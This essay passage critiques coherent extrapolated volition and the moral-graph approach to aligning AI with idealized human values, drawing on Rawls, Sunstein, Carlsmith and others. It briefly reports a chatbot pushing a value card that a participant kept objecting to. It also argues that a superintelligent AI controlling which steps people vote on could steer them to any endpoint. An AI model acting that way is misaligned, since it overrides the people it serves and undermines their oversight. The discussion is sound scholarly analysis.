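The best-known proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) suggested as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

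CEV extends this to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agree and leave people's options open where the wishes are too hard to predict.

Agreement here isn't a majority vote. A weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 percent, and steering the world toward one specific outcome should take more agreement than preventing one. (While still writing the essay, Yudkowsky began to think that these rules might belong to a later stage, so that they wouldn't stop people from replacing the whole system.)

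A present consensus is neither sufficient nor necessary for CEV, because people's agreements and disagreements could both change once they knew more. CEV also requires a measure of how strongly people feel, which neither Polis nor the moral graph recorded in the 2023 votes.

Yudkowsky also asks how far an extrapolation goes. Its *distance* is short if you would readily agree once someone explained the result to you, medium if you would first need a long education and much argument, and long if your present self couldn't understand it at all. He thinks people acting for a friend should keep to short distances, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. By that standard, the published abortion interview went wrong when the chatbot submitted a card whose scope the participant kept objecting to.

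### Small steps that people can check

Klingefjord and colleagues offer the moral graph as an alternative to CEV. They object that under CEV, an AI would have to guess people's deeper wishes from their behavior, and nobody could read the resulting goal to check whether it was right. A moral graph puts the values in writing, so people can audit it and trace a chatbot's bad behavior to a particular value and context.

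Each arrow in the graph idealizes values by a single step, and voters only have to see that the step was a gain in wisdom. They don't need a theory of where moral learning ends or a final principle such as maximizing pleasure. In Yudkowsky's terms, the graph is meant to replace one long extrapolation with many short ones.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could keep extending the graph. It would propose new values and arrows, and people would check them, either directly or by checking weaker AI systems that did so. As evidence that this could work, the researchers point out that participants could judge stories about changes they had never lived through, and that people accepted values others had voted wiser than their own.

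The Meaning Alignment Institute attaches three conditions to this hope. The AI must be unable to make any step sound good, people must still be able to follow its reasoning, and a series of sound steps must not end in a "biased or bizarre" graph. Even for the 2023 graph, nobody has shown that the first condition holds, because participants never read a story that argued for the opposite step. The second condition gets harder to meet as the steps move beyond human experience, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the graph may do poorly where no human has yet become wise. The third could fail even if the first two were fully met.

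Anyone who wants to use the 2023 results for idealization has to rely on at least one of these inferences:

1. People agree on certain values now, so those values are a fair starting point.
2. People accept each step, so they would accept the value at the end of the chain.
3. People agree, so they are probably right.
4. Americans agree, so people in general would.

### Whether shared values are a fair starting point

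Yudkowsky concedes that idealizations starting from different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, although they might also all lead to the same one.

Starting from shared values leaves out everything the parties disagree about, even though it seems fair because it favors neither party. Some of what it leaves out may be what reflection most needs to consider. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 reacting to the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A designer in 1800 who kept only the values with 85 percent support among voters would have left opposition to slavery out of the starting point for reflection.

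Minority convictions are often wrong, but reflection is supposed to reveal which ones are, and it can't do that for a conviction the designers have already removed. A fair starting point for thinking about abortion would include both the girl's freedom to decide and the life of the unborn child, even though there would be no consensus that either should decide the question. CEV does better, at least in theory, because it starts from everything that everyone wants.

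Shared values have a stronger claim to serve as rules while people continue to disagree. The philosopher John Rawls developed a version of this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which asks how citizens with irreconcilable religious and moral views could live under the same just institutions. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which each citizen supports the same principles of justice for reasons from their own view. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because the state should not judge religious questions. Neither would drop the principle if they gained more power, which distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a truce.

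Rawls would probably have found a real but abstract consensus familiar. He described a *constitutional consensus*, in which people agree on certain basic rights but dispute their exact content and limits, and he thought it could deepen over time into an overlapping consensus. He might therefore have seen agreement on an "unbiased" chatbot as a respectable beginning.

Rawls would have been less sympathetic to a consensus that the procedure produced. If an opponent of abortion accepts a card only because the interview left out the child, the acceptance doesn't come from that person's own view. Rawls also didn't want to find principles by surveying existing views and striking a balance between them, which he called being political in the wrong way. He confined his consensus to basic political questions and never meant it as a starting point for a complete account of what people should want.

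Cass Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept an outcome without sharing a reason for it, are even less ambitious. Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. They may all know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. A real but abstract consensus is of this second kind and settles few cases.

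Agreement on a case is more useful for running a chatbot, but it may not survive idealization. A Republican and a Democrat can both want the girl to see a counselor while hoping for different results. If they learned that most such counselors leave the decision to the girl, the Republican might withdraw support. If they learned that most steer her away from abortion, the Democrat might. In either case, the agreement depended on their not knowing this, and CEV would start by giving them more knowledge. If the elicitation procedure had produced the agreement, it would lack even the practical merit Sunstein sees in such compromises, that people can accept them without giving up their deepest commitments.

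### Where a chain of accepted steps can end

Suppose that the abortion scenario has three values. Under "Teaching", the chatbot helps the girl follow her religion's teaching. Under "Conscience", it helps her follow her own conscience within her faith. Under "Autonomy", it helps her make an informed choice, whatever her faith says. The voters fall into three equal groups:

| Group | Ranking, wisest first | Is Conscience wiser than Teaching? | Is Autonomy wiser than Conscience? | Is Autonomy wiser than Teaching? |
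|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | Autonomy, Conscience, Teaching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate | Conscience, Teaching, Autonomy | Yes | No | No |
| Traditional | Teaching, Autonomy, Conscience | No | Yes | No |
| Share saying yes | | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The voters' views all make sense. The traditional voters, for example, think an honest break with religion is better than bending it to suit oneself. Yet each step wins two thirds of the vote, while two thirds of the voters think the endpoint is less wise than the starting value. A ranking that follows the arrows would put Autonomy first.

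Counting the votes by party might not reveal the problem. If each of the three groups is half Republican and half Democratic, 67 percent of each party accept each step, and the same percentage reject the result. A direct vote between Teaching and Autonomy would reveal the problem, but the moral graph's software put only a small fraction of the possible pairs to a vote.

More support for each step helps, up to a point. If everyone votes on every step and ranks the values consistently, the share of people who prefer the endpoint to the starting value is at least

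1 − n × (1 − s)

where n is the number of steps and s is the share that accepts each one. Every step can lose at most a further 1 − s of the voters, and whoever accepts all the steps must also prefer the endpoint. With 90 percent support for each step, at least 80 percent prefer the endpoint after two steps. After five steps the guarantee is down to 50 percent, and after nine it is only 10 percent. These are worst cases, and real chains would usually do better. But the 2023 graph required only a majority for an arrow, and a superintelligent AI could add a great many steps.

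The AI would also choose which steps to propose. In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that under majority rule, whoever sets the order of votes can nearly always lead a group from any option to any other, one vote at a time. This holds when options differ in two or more respects and people prefer those closer to their own ideal. An AI with that power could decide where people ended up without deceiving them, even if they checked and approved every step. Such a sequence of steps is harder to find when each one needs much more than a bare majority.

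A defender of the moral graph can reply that a direct vote on the endpoint misses the purpose of moral learning. Someone who has only lived by Teaching may be unable to judge Autonomy fairly without first understanding Conscience, just as a student can't judge a proof from its first and last lines. This is a good reply, and it suggests a better test in which researchers could take the same people through the entire chain, story by story, and then ask whether the last value is wiser than the first.

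The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that people who agree now would keep agreeing as they reflected further. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether most people with power would eventually converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They consider present agreement weak evidence of such convergence.

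One of their reasons is that much of what people agree on is useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want good health. But with enough technology to pursue their goals to the limit, they would build very different lives. Many of the values in the abortion scenario seem similarly useful to people with different goals. Both parties can want the girl to think clearly, because each expects clear thinking to lead her to the answer it favors.

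Another reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. The moral graph's participants spent about 15 minutes on theirs. Two people who walk 10 meters from the same spot must still be close together, but that is little evidence of how close they would be after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 5 degrees, they are less than a meter apart after 10 meters and almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles.

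Moorhouse and MacAskill also think people conform to avoid disapproval or conflict, and that their beliefs often change to match. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Agreement that comes from pressure might not last once the pressure is gone.

They would presumably treat a real but abstract consensus as a list of improvements worth making soon, not as a forecast. A consensus produced by the procedure would be weaker still, since other people would reflect by other procedures. They expect advanced AI to correct many factual and logical mistakes, which should remove some disagreements, but they see no reason why people who start from different views and reflect in different ways should reach the same conclusions. They put more hope in partial agreement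 combined with trade and compromise. That would fit the 2023 findings better than CEV does, because parties can bargain without first coming to share the same values.

### Whether agreement is evidence of moral truth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature, because what one person thinks is good, another thinks is bad. The inference from consensus to truth reverses this argument, on the idea that if disagreement counts against moral truth, perhaps agreement counts in its favor.

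How much the consensus can support depends on why people agree. When several witnesses give the same account of a robbery, their agreement is poor evidence if they rehearsed together. Participants in the moral graph experiment all talked to the same interviewer and read stories by the same model. If the interviewer or the stories produced the agreement, it is evidence about GPT-4 and its instructions. A real but abstract consensus is stronger evidence, but much of it can be explained without anyone having detected a moral truth. For example, people agree that a chatbot should have good qualities because the statement excludes nothing they want.

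Some *moral realists*, who hold that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, would not be swayed by either agreement or disagreement. Enoch argues in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that disagreement does not undermine his own strong form of realism. If moral truths don't depend on what people think, they stay true however long people disagree about them, and everyone could agree and still be wrong.

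Other realists expect people to converge under ideal conditions, so it matters a great deal to them which disagreements would survive. In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call a disagreement superficial if it comes from ignorance of the facts, faulty reasoning or self-interest, and fundamental if it would remain after people had corrected all of these. They suspect that some disagreements are fundamental, and one of their main examples is a disagreement among Americans.

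The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found that white Southerners were more likely than Northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. In one experiment, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted he had killed a man in a fight over the man's affair with his fiancée. Southern and Western employers answered more sympathetically than Northern ones, but a similar letter about a car theft produced no such difference. The employers had all read the same facts and had no personal stake in the killing, so they seem to have disagreed about honor.

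*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* disputes this reading. It raises four objections to Nisbett and Cohen's theory that honor norms exist to deter attacks, and argues that they instead regulate competition for prestige. On this account, honor is even further from liberal morality than Doris and Plakias supposed. But because honor's principles keep their appeal and seem plausible in some settings, the article recommends pluralism, the view that more than one set of values can be sound. A moral graph could accommodate pluralism, since it ranks values separately for each context.

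The Meaning Alignment Institute's thesis is that people disagree about slogans but share the values underneath. C. D. Meyers made a similar argument in 2013, defending moral realism on the grounds that people on opposite sides of moral disputes agree about moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, examines that defense and concludes that it fails.

Doris and Plakias would probably consider a real but abstract consensus irrelevant, because they would want to know which disagreements remain once people share the facts and reason well. The Northern and Southern employers could all have endorsed "Respect human life" and still answered the letter differently. A procedure that sets disputed commitments aside can't identify the disagreements that would remain, because it removes the fundamental ones together with the superficial ones.

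### From Americans to people in general

The Meaning Alignment Institute wants one model that works for Republicans, for Democrats and across cultures. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their process would work in places such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

Republicans and Democrats are fairly similar by world standards. Nearly all grew up with elections, advertising and the idea that adults run their own lives. Doris and Plakias describe a study in which American and Chinese students read about officials who framed an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The Chinese students were less likely to say that the officials had done wrong, and more likely to blame the people who had threatened to riot. Americans in a sample balanced by party could agree almost completely about such a case, and their answers would not show that people elsewhere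 see it differently.

Americans are also only about 4 percent of humanity. If 90 percent of them accepted a value and 40 percent of everyone else did, worldwide support would be 42 percent. CEV is supposed to draw on all of humankind, so the American figure would hardly affect it.

Surveys of industrializing countries suggest that the rest of the world is moving toward liberal values, but Moorhouse and MacAskill offer several explanations that would give no reason to expect the trend to continue: liberal countries happened to win the major wars, liberal values may suit economies that depend on educated workers, and countries that fit in benefit more from trade. They add that it's unsurprising if people raised on modern values see the move toward them as progress.

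If other countries disagreed, Klingefjord and colleagues would expect the conflict to show up as cycles in the graph. They would respond by training separate models or using another method, such as a vote. Either could be sensible, but training separate models would mean giving up on a single model that people everywhere consider wise, and a vote would leave the losers with a model they might not consider wise.

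### Who decides what counts as better reflection

Fred's case is easy because the diamond's location is a fact. When people disagree about what to value for its own sake, there may be no such fact to check, so the outcome depends entirely on the conditions under which they reflect, which someone has to choose.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks us to imagine a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. If you are an altruist, should your idealized self read it? You might call it brainwashing now, but after reading it you would say it had opened your eyes. Requiring your idealized self to know everything doesn't settle the question, because the dispute is over whether reading the novel would count as learning something.

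Carlsmith considers letting people choose their own way of reflecting, but they may be as torn about that as about anything else. Letting them choose as they would after ideal reflection is circular, like picking a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. It also isn't enough for people to approve of the procedure after going through it, since thoroughly brainwashed people would approve of their brainwashing too.

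The moral graph's designers made this choice before interviewing anyone. They designed the interview to set slogans aside and to treat people's own experiences, and what they pay attention to, as closer to what they really care about. A church could design an interviewer that treats personal feelings as the distraction and keeps asking what scripture and the wisest members of the congregation would advise. With either interviewer, participants might feel understood and agree more at the end than at the start. The two interviewers would still produce different graphs, and a survey of participants' satisfaction could not show which one had idealized people's values and which had replaced them.

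The best reply to this worry uses an analogy from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. The sailors can't put the ship in dry dock, so they replace one plank at a time while standing on the others. Revising values seems to work the same way. People can't set aside all of their values to choose the right way of revising them, but they don't need to, because they can judge one value using the values they aren't currently questioning. On this view, some circularity is unavoidable, and it does no more harm in ethics than in science.

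This reply works only for procedures that people can revise completely, as the sailors can replace any plank, including those used in earlier repairs. CEV allows for this in principle, because the AI would first ask what procedure people would prefer to CEV itself. In the moral graph, participants can dispute a value but not the definition of a value or of wisdom. They have no way to record that the church's interview is wiser than the designers'. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that others will build more legitimate processes, but that would require a separate project.

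Participants also have to judge each change by the values still in place. An opponent of abortion should be able to check whether the winning value at the end of the chain still reflects concern for the child. This is easier if the procedure records the commitments it sets aside and why, so that later participants can restore them. Yudkowsky considered a similar safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the final outcome of CEV and could only approve it or stop it. But he also asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, since Americans in 1800 might have vetoed much of what Americans now value most. An objection from the people who started the process is therefore a reason to re-examine the steps, which may turn out to be sound.

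Carlsmith argues that even under a good procedure, your idealized selves are only advisers, and you can reject their advice even if they all agree. On his view, a real but abstract consensus would be sound advice that leaves most hard choices open. If the procedure itself created the consensus, Republicans and Democrats would at least learn what they tend to say after one particular kind of interview. They could weigh that consensus as they would the opinion of a friend whose leanings they know.
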